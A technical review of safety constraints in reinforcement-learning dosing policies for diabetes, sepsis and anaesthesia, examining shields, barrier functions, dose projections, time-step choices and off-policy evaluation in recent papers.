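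At each five-minute step, the shield works like this:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it pushes the policy towards a rescue snack of about 15 g of carbohydrate and away from any insulin. No forecast is needed.
2. Between 60 and 80, it makes no forecasts and leaves the decision largely to the policy. Small forecasting errors in this range had led to repeated, unnecessary snacks.
3. At 80 or above, it takes the bolus sizes that the policy considers most probable, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair.
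4. It flags a pair if the lowest predicted value is below 80 or the highest is above a threshold set somewhat under 180.
5. It subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of each flagged pair's probability, rescales the probabilities and lets the policy choose again.

The penalty therefore shifts probability from a risky action to the policy's other options. A penalty of 5 multiplies the risky action's probability by about 0.0067 before rescaling. If the policy assigns 90% probability to a risky dose and 10% to a safe one, the penalty lowers the risky dose's probability to about 6%. But if the risky dose starts at 99.9%, its probability only falls to 87%. Larger penalties work better, but none sets a probability to exactly zero, so the penalty is not a hard constraint.

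Another problem arises if the shield flags every pair it has examined. Equal penalties leave the order of those pairs unchanged, and the published formula shifts some of their probability to boluses that were not on the list, whose effects nobody has forecast.

The margin between 70 and 80 mg/dL allows for forecasting errors. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model has a probability of at most α of overestimating glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, then a pair that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above until the end of the forecast with probability at least 1 − α.

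### Gains with the shield

The next table shows the change in time in range on new patients, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
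| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Without PCPO, the average gain is about 6 points, a little more than half of what the policies lost on new patients. The abstract's gains of 13% to 14% are the best results, from two algorithms and one type of diabetes. For type 1, the paper reports an average gain of 6.08 points, but the average over all eight algorithms is 4.5. Excluding CUP and PCPO, the two cases where the shield didn't help, gives an average close to the higher figure. CRPO's gain of 11.8 points is also doubtful, because the reported spread over three runs is exactly zero, which may mean only one run was counted.

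Time in range treats low and high glucose alike, whereas a safety rule often concerns only one of them. Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield made of fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It forces a snack below 70 mg/dL and blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forces a correction unless much insulin is still active. These are the average rates of low and high glucose events for the seven algorithms other than PCPO:

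| Patients | Event | No shield | Forecasting shield | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | low | 11.9% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| | high | 2.6% | 1.9% | 12.0% |
| Type 2, pump | low | 10.1% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| | high | 2.9% | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| Type 2, no pump | low | 15.2% | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| | high | 0.9% | 1.4% | 8.4% |

The paper does not define the unit of these rates precisely. They cannot simply be the time spent out of range, because they and the time in range don't add up to 100%. The shields can still be usefully compared. The forecasting shield gives better overall control, while the fixed rules prevent low glucose much more effectively but lead to more high glucose. If the only constraint were that glucose must never fall below 70, the fixed rules would be the better choice, although neither shield comes close to meeting that constraint.

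Some of the forecasting shield's benefit may come from a fixed rule rather than from its forecasts. The rule discourages all but the two smallest bolus levels while glucose is between 70 and 180, and the experiments do not test it by itself.

### Cases the shield did not repair

PCPO's policies were so poor that the shield raised their time in range by at most 3 percentage points. The shield can only reweight the actions a policy proposes, so it can do little for a policy that almost always proposes harmful ones. In type 2 patients without a pump, fixed rules worked slightly better with PCPO than the forecasts did, with a time in range of 47.3% against 45.4%.

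For patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose less steady under three of the algorithms (PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag), raising its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) by 4 to 5 points. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the rescue snacks, which raise glucose sharply, and consider the added variation acceptable if low readings become rarer. In a synthetic dataset, however, an analyst might mistake those sudden rises for a feature of the disease.

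Forecasting errors explain why the proven guarantee helps so little in some groups. The model's average error is only 2.8 mg/dL on evaluation data from the simulator, which makes a margin of 10 look generous. The errors in a separate test on unseen patients are much larger:

| Average error, mg/dL | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2, pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
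| Type 2, no pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error exceeds the margin. For children with type 1 diabetes, a forecast of 85 could easily mean an actual value of 60, and the shield would allow the dose. Adapting the model to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10% compared with using one set of weights for each type of diabetes. Kwon and colleagues report the shield's results for all ages together, so it is unclear whether the shield protected children less well than adults, though the forecast errors suggest that it did.

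They also tested what happens when patients ignore some recommendations. With PPO-Lag and the shield, time in range was 84.4% when patients followed every recommendation and 80.7% when they followed half. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the penalty that gave the best result for each level of compliance. Illness, stress and unannounced meals could disrupt the forecasts more seriously.

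Kwon and colleagues do not give the shielded policies' training reward, so any loss of reward is unknown. The shield made the evaluation 33 to 41 times slower. A patient at home can wait a few seconds for advice that comes every five minutes, but a team that wants 10,000 trajectories would face that delay at nearly every step of each one.

### Limits on averages and limits on steps

The training methods in that experiment mostly limit an average cost. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, 2026) compares such a method with one that constrains every step. Both control an insulin pump directly.

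The Lagrangian controller is meant to limit the time glucose spends below 90 mg/dL to 5% and the time above 140 mg/dL to 20%. A third constraint limits the insulin still active in the body to about 6 units by day and 3 at night. An adjustable penalty enforces each constraint.

The other controller uses a *barrier*, a measure of the distance to a limit. For the lower limit, the barrier is h = G − 90, and each step has to satisfy this condition:

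**h(next) ≥ (1 − η) · h(now)**

If η is 0.1 and glucose is 100, the distance to the lower limit of 90 is 10 and must still be at least 9 after the next step, so glucose may fall no lower than 99. At 140 it could fall by 5. The permitted fall shrinks as glucose approaches 90, so glucose never crosses that limit if the condition holds at every step. The upper limit of 140 has its own barrier. In practice, training penalises breaches of these conditions and uses a simple linear model of the patient to predict the next reading, so the barrier is not an absolute guarantee either.

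Baldisseri and colleagues tested both on virtual adults with randomly varied meals and compared them with a hospital protocol from Yale and a reinforcement-learning controller without constraints.

| Share of time | Yale protocol | No constraints | Lagrangian | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adult: below 70 | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| First adult: below 90 | 3.7% | 18.3% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| First adult: above 140 | 57.4% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 45.2% |
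| Ten adults: below 90 | 12.4% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Ten adults: between 90 and 140 | 27.5% | 42.7% | 39.0% | 40.1% |

In the first adult, the Lagrangian controller met its limit for low glucose but spent more than twice the permitted time above 140. Averaged over all ten adults, it also exceeded the 5% limit for low glucose, at 7.5%. A theorem about expected costs doesn't guarantee that the limits hold when training ends after 100 episodes or when the constraints can't all be met. Carbohydrate from a large meal may raise glucose faster than insulin can lower it, and the barrier controller exceeded 140 just as often.

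The barrier controller was much better at preventing low glucose, and its results were consistent across the ten adults, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points in the share of time below 90. It spent slightly less time in the target range than the unconstrained controller, a small loss given the large reduction in low readings. The comparison does not isolate the effect of constraining each step, because the Lagrangian controller also corrects its actions while running. Baldisseri and colleagues do not say whether they trained a separate controller for each adult, so the results may not show how either method performs on patients it was not trained on.

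The first adult was a favourable example for both constrained methods. With the barrier, this adult spent 0.2% of the time below 90, while the other nine spent about 4%, if the figures cover similar periods.

### The length of the time step

The way researchers prepare training data can also leave a policy facing unfamiliar conditions. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from stored records without trying anything on patients. Clinicians act at irregular times, so researchers often divide each record into equal time windows and average what happened in each. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) tests how this affects the finished policy.

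Averaging can hide dangerous values. Glucose readings of 50 and 170 mg/dL in the same window average to 110, which looks harmless. Averaging can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. If a nurse measures a glucose of 250 at 9:00 and increases the insulin at 9:14, both events fall in the window from 8:00 to 12:00. A common method pairs the increase with the average glucose from the previous window, which might be 120, so the reading of 250 appears to follow the increase. In intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, this reversal affected more than 70% of the cases in which an insulin adjustment followed an abnormal reading within the same window. Sepsis records have a similar problem with timing.

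In the simulated trial by Frost and colleagues, a competent but imperfect policy acted as the clinician. It treated 18 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes and could change the insulin rate only at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. They trained three offline algorithms on this data and on three resampled versions of it, with 50 training runs for each combination. They then tested the trained policies on six new patients.

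| Training data | Performance with irregular decision times |
|---|---|
| Original intervals | better than the simulated clinician with both algorithms that try to improve on the data |
| 10-minute steps | modestly better with one algorithm |
| 2-hour windows | no better than the clinician |
| 4-hour windows | worse than the clinician with all three algorithms, and up to 60% worse than with the original intervals |

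The third algorithm, which only imitates the clinician, was the most dangerous after training on windowed data. Nearly all its episodes ended early because glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600.

Shorter steps are not necessarily safer. The 10-minute version replaces one insulin rate that lasted two hours with twelve decisions. A policy trained on it can come to rely on being able to adjust the rate after ten minutes. If that policy is then used with two-hour steps, a high rate will stay in place for the full two hours.

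The failure was also hard to detect from the data. Frost and colleagues estimated each policy's performance from the same kind of records used to train it, as most studies do. The estimates were 1.5 to 3 times too high for policies trained on 2-hour or 4-hour windows, but reasonably accurate for the original data and for 10-minute steps.

In this simulator, the time between decisions does not depend on the patient's condition. Real clinicians return sooner to patients who are getting worse, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a hospital. Few researchers would have noticed the effect there. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had resampled their data. Only three had tested a policy in a prospective trial on people, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on historical records.

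### Generating patients unlike the training data

None of these experiments tested a generator, so what follows is inference. Suppose a team trains a generator on data from adults with diabetes, then uses it to generate data for children. Rules that only require counting, such as the cap of eight boluses a day, should still hold if the program enforces them at every step, but limits on glucose probably will not.

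The frequency of low glucose in the new records may reflect a policy suited to adults rather than anything true of children. A researcher could then conclude that children have far more low readings than they do.

A shield inside the generator can avoid forecasting errors of 30 mg/dL by using the simulator's own equations. But if the patient model learned from records that contain no children, the shield and the generated records would share the same wrong assumptions about how children respond to insulin, and the violation rate would be zero even though the physiology was wrong.

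A sensible test would copy the design of Kwon and colleagues. The team would leave one group of patients out of training, use the generator to simulate that group, and compare the rate of violations per trajectory with the rate in the real patients from that group.

The time step should be checked separately. The sepsis data in *The Health Gym* come in four-hour windows, the length that did the most harm in the simulated trial. A generator that reproduces such data perfectly also reproduces any reversed order of cause and effect in them. Dosing limits would not correct this, because a dose within its limit can still appear before the reading that prompted it.

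## Hospital records: dosing policies learned from past care

A simulated patient can receive any dose, but a hospital record contains only the treatment that staff gave. Researchers who train a dosing policy on such records therefore can't observe how patients respond to it. They can count how often its recommendations break a rule using only the records and the rule, but they have to estimate how patients would have fared under the policy, because it was never used to treat them.

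### What a stored record can show

Suppose a rule requires adequate fluid before any high-dose vasopressor. A program goes through a stored record, gives the policy the patient's state at each step, and checks the recommendation:

| Time | Clinician gave | Policy recommends | Check against the record | Check against the policy's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 1,500 ml of fluid | no treatment | permitted | permitted |
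| 12:00 | low-dose vasopressor | high-dose vasopressor | permitted | violation |

The vasopressor passes the check against the record because the clinician had already given the fluid, but the patient would have received no fluid if the policy had chosen the treatment.

When a generator uses the policy, the policy's earlier choices make up the patient's history. A violation rate measured on stored records may carry over reasonably well to the generated data for a limit on a single dose, but it is a poor guide for rules about order, intervals or totals.

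A hospital record doesn't show whether a patient who was given fluids would have survived without them. Researchers have to infer this from patients who looked similar but were treated differently, and the inference goes wrong if those patients differed in some way that nobody recorded.

### Sepsis policies and a treatment guideline

*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) trains sepsis policies on 15,415 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. It divides the first 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and gives a reward only at the end, +1 if the patient survives and −1 if not. The main policy uses vital signs, laboratory results and clinical notes. It also uses the timing of the measurements and notes, because staff monitor sicker patients more closely.

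At each step the policy chooses one of three fluid levels and one of three vasopressor levels, giving nine possible actions. These actions are a coarser version of those in the AI Clinician, a 2018 sepsis policy that later became the subject of a safety case. The highest vasopressor level covers every dose from 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute upwards. A normal high dose and a tenfold overdose are therefore the same action, and no violation rate based on these actions can detect an excessive dose.

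The rules come from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international treatment guideline. Two examples are high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluid, and continued aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised. The cost C is 1 for a step that breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

**loss = usual loss + λ · (average of C over the steps − 0.10)**

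The limit of 0.10 allows violations in 10% of steps on average. It affects the learned policy only if training keeps adjusting λ, the Lagrangian penalty. If λ is fixed, the limit only subtracts a constant from the loss, which does not change which policy has the smallest loss.

In the table, "structured data" means measurements without clinical notes. The estimated value is the predicted average reward, and the last column is the violation rate multiplied by 12.2, the average number of steps in a stay.

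| Policy | Estimated value | Steps that break a rule | Violations per average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.528 | 7.9% | 0.96 |
| Unconstrained, structured data | 0.591 | 18.2% | 2.2 |
| Unconstrained, all data | 0.679 | 13.1% | 1.6 |
| Constrained, structured data | 0.582 | 7.8% | 0.95 |
| Constrained, all data | 0.662 | 5.3% | 0.65 |

The penalty more than halves the violation rate of both policies. Better information about the patient also lowers the rate, even without a penalty, because a policy that can't detect whether a patient has stabilised has little basis for stopping fluids at the right time.

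The limit is loose because clinicians already met it, so a policy could violate the guideline more often than they did and still satisfy the constraint. A violation rate of 5.3% per step could also affect many patients. About 49% of average-length stays would contain at least one violation if violations were independent, though the share could be as low as about 5% if they were concentrated in a few stays.

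### Why violations remain in the sepsis policies

One reason is the training method, implicit Q-learning. It estimates how much better each recorded treatment turned out than expected for a patient in that state. The policy then learns to imitate clinicians, giving more weight to treatments that turned out better. Clinicians broke the rules in 7.9% of steps, so the policy also imitates some violations, much as a generator copies violations in its training data.

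This weighting may also explain why unconstrained policies break the rules more often than clinicians do. Patients who have stabilised usually survive. If the state doesn't fully show that a patient was stable, the method may attribute the survival to the aggressive fluids the patient was still receiving.

The penalty also leaves forbidden actions possible. An action mask could remove them here, since the rules depend on the current state and action.

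However, zero violations might not be the right target. The guideline is meant for typical patients, and a clinician may have good reason to limit fluid in someone with heart failure. A mask would forbid that treatment along with the mistakes. The 7.9% figure counts justified exceptions and errors alike, so it isn't the clinicians' error rate.

Both constrained policies finished well below the 10% limit on violations. If breaking the rules raised the reward, a correctly adjusted λ would have fallen until violations rose back towards 10%. The limit therefore probably had little effect on the final rates, and lowering it to 5% might not have halved them.

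Compliance appeared to lower the estimated value of the policy that used all data by only 0.017. But Liang and colleagues give a value of 0.574 for a structured-data policy in their main results and 0.591 in the table on constraints, a difference that is also 0.017. The two values may reflect different configurations, but a discrepancy as large as the drop itself makes the drop hard to interpret.

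### Propofol and ketamine with hard dose ceilings

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, put hard limits on actual infusion rates. Propofol is an anaesthetic that can lower blood pressure, and ketamine is another anaesthetic that may allow a lower propofol dose. Their data cover 614 episodes of anaesthesia in burn patients aged 65 or over. The policy changes the propofol rate by up to 15 micrograms per kilogram per minute and sets a ketamine rate between 0 and 20. Its reward is:

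**2 · (1 if blood pressure is in range) − 0.01 · predicted inflammation − 0.005 · propofol rate − 0.02 · max(ketamine rate − 10, 0)**

Ketamine at its maximum of 20 lowers the reward by only 0.2 points, a tenth of the reward for keeping mean blood pressure between 65 and 90 mmHg. A reward like this discourages high doses but can't rule them out, so the system has three further safeguards.

During training, conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records, where the estimate is least reliable. Without this correction, a policy tends to choose doses whose value is overestimated because the records contain few or no examples of them.

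After the policy has chosen a dose, a projection enforces four limits:

| | Propofol | Ketamine |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate (micrograms/kg/min) | 100 | 20 |
| Largest change in five minutes | 20 | 5 |

The system also withholds its recommendation when a confidence score is too low. The score depends on how uncertain the inflammation forecasts are, how recent the measurements are, and how much several estimates of the action's value disagree. It abstained in 7.3% of decisions, leaving those to the clinician.

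| Policy | Breaches of a hard limit | "Unsafe actions" | Time with low blood pressure | Propofol per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | – | 6.8% | 18.4% | 918 mg |
| Rule-based protocol | – | 12.4% | 21.6% | 1,024 mg |
| Without projection | 4.2% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 756 mg |
| Full system | 0.0% | 2.1% | 14.2% | 807 mg |

The policy without projection used less propofol than the imitation of clinicians and still exceeded a hard limit in 4.2% of cases.

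### Zero violations by design

The projection replaces any rate above 100 with 100, so even a policy that picked doses at random would have a violation rate of zero on any test set. The 0.0% therefore provides no evidence that the policy learned to dose safely.

The projection caused the drop in violations from 4.2% to zero. Yuan and colleagues credit conservative training, but according to their methods, the comparison policy with the 4.2% rate already had that training and lacked only the projection. The experiment didn't include a policy without conservative training, so it can't show what that training contributed.

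The policy's range also makes some of the limits impossible to break. A policy whose ketamine rates only go up to 20 can't exceed a ceiling of 20. If it acts once every five minutes, it can't break the limit on changes in propofol either, because each action changes propofol by at most 15. Yuan and colleagues count only breaches of a ceiling, so if the comparison policy had the same range, all of its violations must have been breaches of the propofol ceiling.

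The design controls only the rate set on the pump, so dosing can still go wrong in several ways. If the record gives a weight of 80 kg for a patient who weighs 60 kg, a weight-based rate of 100 is actually 133. None of the four limits restricts the total dose, so the policy could run propofol at the maximum rate for hours. The limits can also conflict. If a clinician has set propofol to 130 before the system takes over, the system must lower it by 30 within five minutes to meet the ceiling of 100, but the second rule allows a change of at most 20. The system has to break one of the two rules, and the published violation rate would count only a breach of the ceiling.

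The 2.1% rate of "unsafe actions", by contrast, depends on the test patients. The paper doesn't make clear what counts as unsafe, but the category evidently covers more than exceeding the ceilings, since the full system never did that. The rate may also depend on the abstentions. If the 2.1% covers only decisions in which the system made a recommendation, and clinicians acted unsafely in 6.8% of the rest, the combined rate is about 2.4%.

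A generator has no clinician to take over when the policy abstains. At one decision every five minutes, a two-and-a-half-hour procedure has 30 decisions, and about 90% of such records would contain at least one abstention if abstentions were independent. Discarding them would leave few records. It would be more practical to fill the gaps with doses from a model trained to imitate clinicians, as long as the projection also applied to those doses.

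### Limits inferred from clinicians' decisions

Besides written guidelines and dose ceilings, clinicians follow many unwritten limits, such as how quickly to change a dose in a frail patient. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) describes a way to learn such limits, called the Constraint Transformer.

The general method assumes that clinicians pursue a known reward while respecting unknown constraints. In its usual form, the probability of a treatment history is proportional to this:

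**exp(total reward) × probability that every step is permitted**

Training compares the clinicians' histories with those of a policy trained only to maximize reward. If the policy takes an action that clinicians avoid, the program treats the action as probably forbidden and assigns it a cost. A new policy then learns to earn reward while keeping the cost low, and the comparison is repeated.

Suppose a reward-seeking policy doubles a vasopressor dose in 20% of steps, while clinicians do so in 0.1%. The program learns a high cost for doubling the dose, but if clinicians often double it when blood pressure has just collapsed, the cost in that situation stays low. The Constraint Transformer makes the cost depend on the patient's history as well as the current state, and learns which steps in the history matter most. It also uses a generative model to simulate unsafe treatment, because hospital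 records contain few examples of it.

The inferred limits are only as reliable as the assumption about clinicians. If the records show that staff often give high-dose vasopressors too early, the method will treat this as permitted, even though the guideline forbids it. The method may also forbid a harmless drug that the hospital rarely stocked, because avoiding a drug out of cost or habit looks the same in the records as avoiding it for safety.

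This approach would add less to a generator trained with a discriminator, because the discriminator already learns to separate real treatment histories from generated ones and so penalises doses that clinicians avoid. An explicit cost function would be easier to inspect and to combine with written rules, but a learned one still produces a neural network score, and nobody can read a maximum dose off it.

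### Keeping patients within the range of the data

Conservative training discourages unusual actions. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, a 2025 conference paper by Yan, Shen and colleagues, argues that this is too narrow because it does not control the states that the actions lead to. For example, a litre of fluid over four hours is a common treatment for low blood pressure, but a policy that gives it twelve times in a row has given the patient 12 litres in two days. Each dose may look ordinary for the patient's blood pressure, but the records may contain no patient in that condition, leaving the policy with no data on which to base its next action.

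Their method therefore adds a *guardian*, which marks out the combinations of states and actions that the data support. A separate safety cost represents medical knowledge about dangerous conditions. In outline, the problem is:

**maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total safety cost] ≤ d and every state and action staying within the supported region**

The safety cost is necessary because treatment within the range of the data can still be unsafe. That range includes all the guideline violations by clinicians in the sepsis records. The guardian instead keeps the policy where a model trained on the records can predict what happens next.

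Yan and colleagues prove that a policy that satisfies both constraints stays in safe and reliable regions, and performs nearly as well as the best policy that the data can support. A guarantee of this kind depends on several conditions:

- The records contain enough patients in the region for the model to predict their response to treatment accurately.
- The guardian recognises when a patient is leaving the region.
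- The safety cost covers the harms that matter.
- Training actually finds a policy that satisfies the constraints.

If the guardian wrongly accepts 1% of steps and the errors are independent, about 17% of 18-step trajectories will contain at least one unsupported step. The constraint again limits only the average safety cost, so a dose ceiling would still need a mask or a projection.

The method suits a generator that simulates care, since a generated patient given 12 litres of fluid would be an artefact of the model. But real patients with unusual cases also lie at the edge of the data, and a strict guardian would remove them from the synthetic records. These are often the most important patients to include in a test dataset.

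### Treatments paired with the wrong state

All these methods learn from pairs of a state and an action, so the state must come before the action. According to Emory University, Tang and colleagues found in a paper in *npj Digital Medicine* that many sepsis studies get this order wrong. The state is usually a summary of a time window, so it is complete only when the window ends. But the studies pair it with the treatment from the same window, which staff may have started hours earlier.

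Suppose a patient's arterial pressure is 55 mmHg at 08:00, and a doctor starts a high-dose vasopressor at 08:30. By 12:00 the pressure has risen to 72 mmHg, and the doctor switches to a low dose.

| Pairing | What the policy learns |
|---|---|
| State at 12:00 with treatment from 08:00 to 12:00 | pressure 72: give a high dose |
| State at 08:00 with treatment from 08:00 to 12:00 | pressure 55: give a high dose |
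| State at 12:00 with treatment from 12:00 to 16:00 | pressure 72: give a low dose |

The first row pairs the treatment with its own result. A policy trained on such pairs would give a high dose to a patient who no longer needs it. Tang and colleagues found this error in 80% of the papers they examined, including their own earlier work. In their simulations, policies trained this way overtreated or undertreated patients in nearly half of all states and did not change mortality. Policies trained on correct pairs reduced mortality by 8 to 10%.

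Misaligned test data hide the error because the policy's recommendations match the records for the wrong reason. Shifting the treatments by one step corrects the misalignment by pairing each state with the treatment from the next window.

The order also affects the count of guideline violations. In the example, suppose the patient had no fluid before the vasopressor but received two litres between 09:00 and 11:00. A check that uses the state at 12:00 would pass the vasopressor because the patient had received adequate fluid by then, even though the fluid came after the vasopressor. The same check can also flag a violation wrongly. If a patient was unstable at 08:00 and fluids had stabilised him by noon, it would flag those fluids as aggressive treatment of a stable patient. Some of the clinicians' 7.9% could come from errors like this.

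Liang and colleagues take each state from the last measurement in its four-hour step. This causes no problem if they pair that state with the treatment from the following step, but their description doesn't make clear whether they do. Their estimated improvement over clinicians is weaker evidence as a result.

Even the corrected order can pair a treatment with a state from before the reading that prompted it, a weakness Frost and colleagues found in insulin records. Shorter steps reduce this error. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared step lengths and got the best overall performance and stability with steps of one or two hours. Liang and colleagues got their highest estimate with four-hour steps (0.679, against 0.661 with one-hour steps), but that comparison depends on the estimates being right.

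### How far to trust the estimated outcomes

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's results from records of other people's decisions. A common approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is a product over all the steps:

**weight = Π (policy's probability of the recorded treatment / clinicians' probability of it)**

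Suppose this ratio is 1.5 at every step for one patient and 0.5 for another. After 12 steps, the weights are about 130 and 0.0002, so the first patient counts for as much as 531,441 patients like the second. The estimate then rests on very few people. The *effective sample size* measures how few:

**effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights**

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size of these 100 patients is 3.9. Liang and colleagues report an effective sample size of 5.8 for four-hour steps. If that figure follows their formula, an importance-sampling estimate from thousands of stays is about as reliable as one from six stays. With one-hour steps, their effective sample size falls to 3.9 because there are more ratios to multiply. Shorter steps preserve the order of events better but make this kind of evaluation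 less reliable.

Liang and colleagues rely mainly on fitted Q-evaluation, which avoids these weights. It trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action, using this rule repeatedly:

**value of an action now = reward now + γ · average value of the policy's next action**

If clinicians rarely chose the policy's next action for similar patients, the network has few examples of it and has to extrapolate. The confidence interval for the main policy's value is narrow (0.673 to 0.686), but it comes from resampling the data, so it doesn't cover errors that every resampled dataset shares, such as missing information about why doctors chose a treatment.

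The clinicians' results provide a simple check on the estimation method, since the records show what happened to their patients. In the MIMIC-III cohort, 13.2% died. With a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the average reward is 0.736. Discounting by 0.99 per step over at most 18 steps can't reduce this below about 0.6, yet the estimate for clinicians is 0.528. The test patients may have been sicker than average, or the "clinician" may be a network that imitates the clinicians. If neither is true, the method is wrong by at least 0.07 on the one policy whose results are known, which is about half the claimed improvement of 0.151.

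Ignoring discounting, that improvement of 0.151 points would correspond to a 7.5-percentage-point drop in mortality, from 13.2% to under 6%. A better choice among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor seems unlikely to reduce mortality that much. Liang and colleagues describe their results as quantitative evidence, not as a substitute for a prospective test.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated the full system with four off-policy methods, all of which scored it 24% to 29% above an imitation of clinicians. They treat this agreement as evidence of a real improvement because the methods make different assumptions. But all four use the same records and share any bias in them. Patients who received ketamine had less inflammation to begin with, and fewer of them died. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but if doctors chose ketamine for patients who looked stronger,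 those patients' better health could still appear as a drug effect in all four estimates.

The blood pressure figures have another weakness. Yuan and colleagues got them by running each policy in a patient model learned from hospital data, and their charts average over all 614 episodes in the main cohort, much of which was probably also training data. They also write that the policy without projection had a slightly higher estimated return than the full system, but their results table shows a lower one on all four measures.

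Some faults are easier to find by testing how a policy responds than by estimating outcomes. In an American Medical Informatics Association conference abstract, Ren and Liao audited two treatment models with counterfactual cases. One, a Medical Decision Transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, which contradicts resuscitation guidelines. The other, which included a form of action shielding and conservative Q-learning, responded consistently.

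This kind of audit does not require estimating survival. A team could run it on a generator by changing one measurement in a patient's history, generating the next treatment many times, and checking whether the average dose moves in a plausible direction. A dose ceiling would not catch this fault, because a policy can lower a dose at the wrong moment without exceeding the maximum.

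## Expert review, safety cases and regulators' requirements

A program can only count violations of rules that someone has written. Suppose 10,000 generated records stay within every dosing limit, but 50 of them show a patient on a ventilator in an ordinary ward, which no rule covers. The violation rate stays at zero until a clinician reads one of the 50 and asks for a new rule. Clinicians may also find that an existing rule is wrong, for instance because it flags care that doctors had good reason to give. There is much less evidence on such reviews than on violation counts, and the most detailed example concerns a dosing policy.

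### Four unsafe scenarios in sepsis

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to the AI Clinician, the 2018 policy that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. They followed the AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), in which a team alternates between defining safety constraints and changing the model to meet them.

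Experts disagree on the right doses in sepsis, so Festor and colleagues looked for decisions that nearly everyone would consider dangerous. They drew on published research and expert opinion, and clinicians refined the list over several rounds. The final list had four scenarios of giving too little or too much of the two treatments. Pressures are in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

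| | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it in that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | arterial pressure below 55 | no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B | arterial pressure above 95 | highest vasopressor level | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | no fluid | 356 of 661 (53.9%) |
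| D | arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid retained | more than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Doctors have no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. The original AI Clinician chose the unsafe option less often than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. The test probably overstates the certainty of these differences, because it treats every decision as independent even though many come from the same patient.

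### The 30-point penalty

The AI Clinician's original reward depends on whether the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points whenever a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios, then retrained the policy. They found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was large enough to change the policy's choices.

| Decisions by | Unsafe decisions | Share of all 984,269 decisions | Compared with clinicians |
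|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | – |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.04% | 6.6% fewer |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.92% | 11.9% fewer |

Retraining removed 1,150 unsafe decisions and left 18,929. An action mask could have removed the rest, as it could have removed the guideline violations in the other sepsis policies. The counts come from the training data, so they don't show how the retrained policy would treat new patients.

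The share of unsafe decisions depends on the denominator. Clinicians' 15,630 decisions in scenario A are 1.6% of all their decisions but 53.7% of those for patients with such low pressure. The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may fit two scenarios, or one of the numbers may be a misprint.

The retrained policy recommends low vasopressor doses more often than the original. Festor and colleagues suggest that it may be treating low blood pressure that the original policy left untreated. However, any vasopressor dose, even one too small to raise blood pressure, takes a decision out of scenario A, so the policy may partly have learned to give just enough to avoid the penalty.

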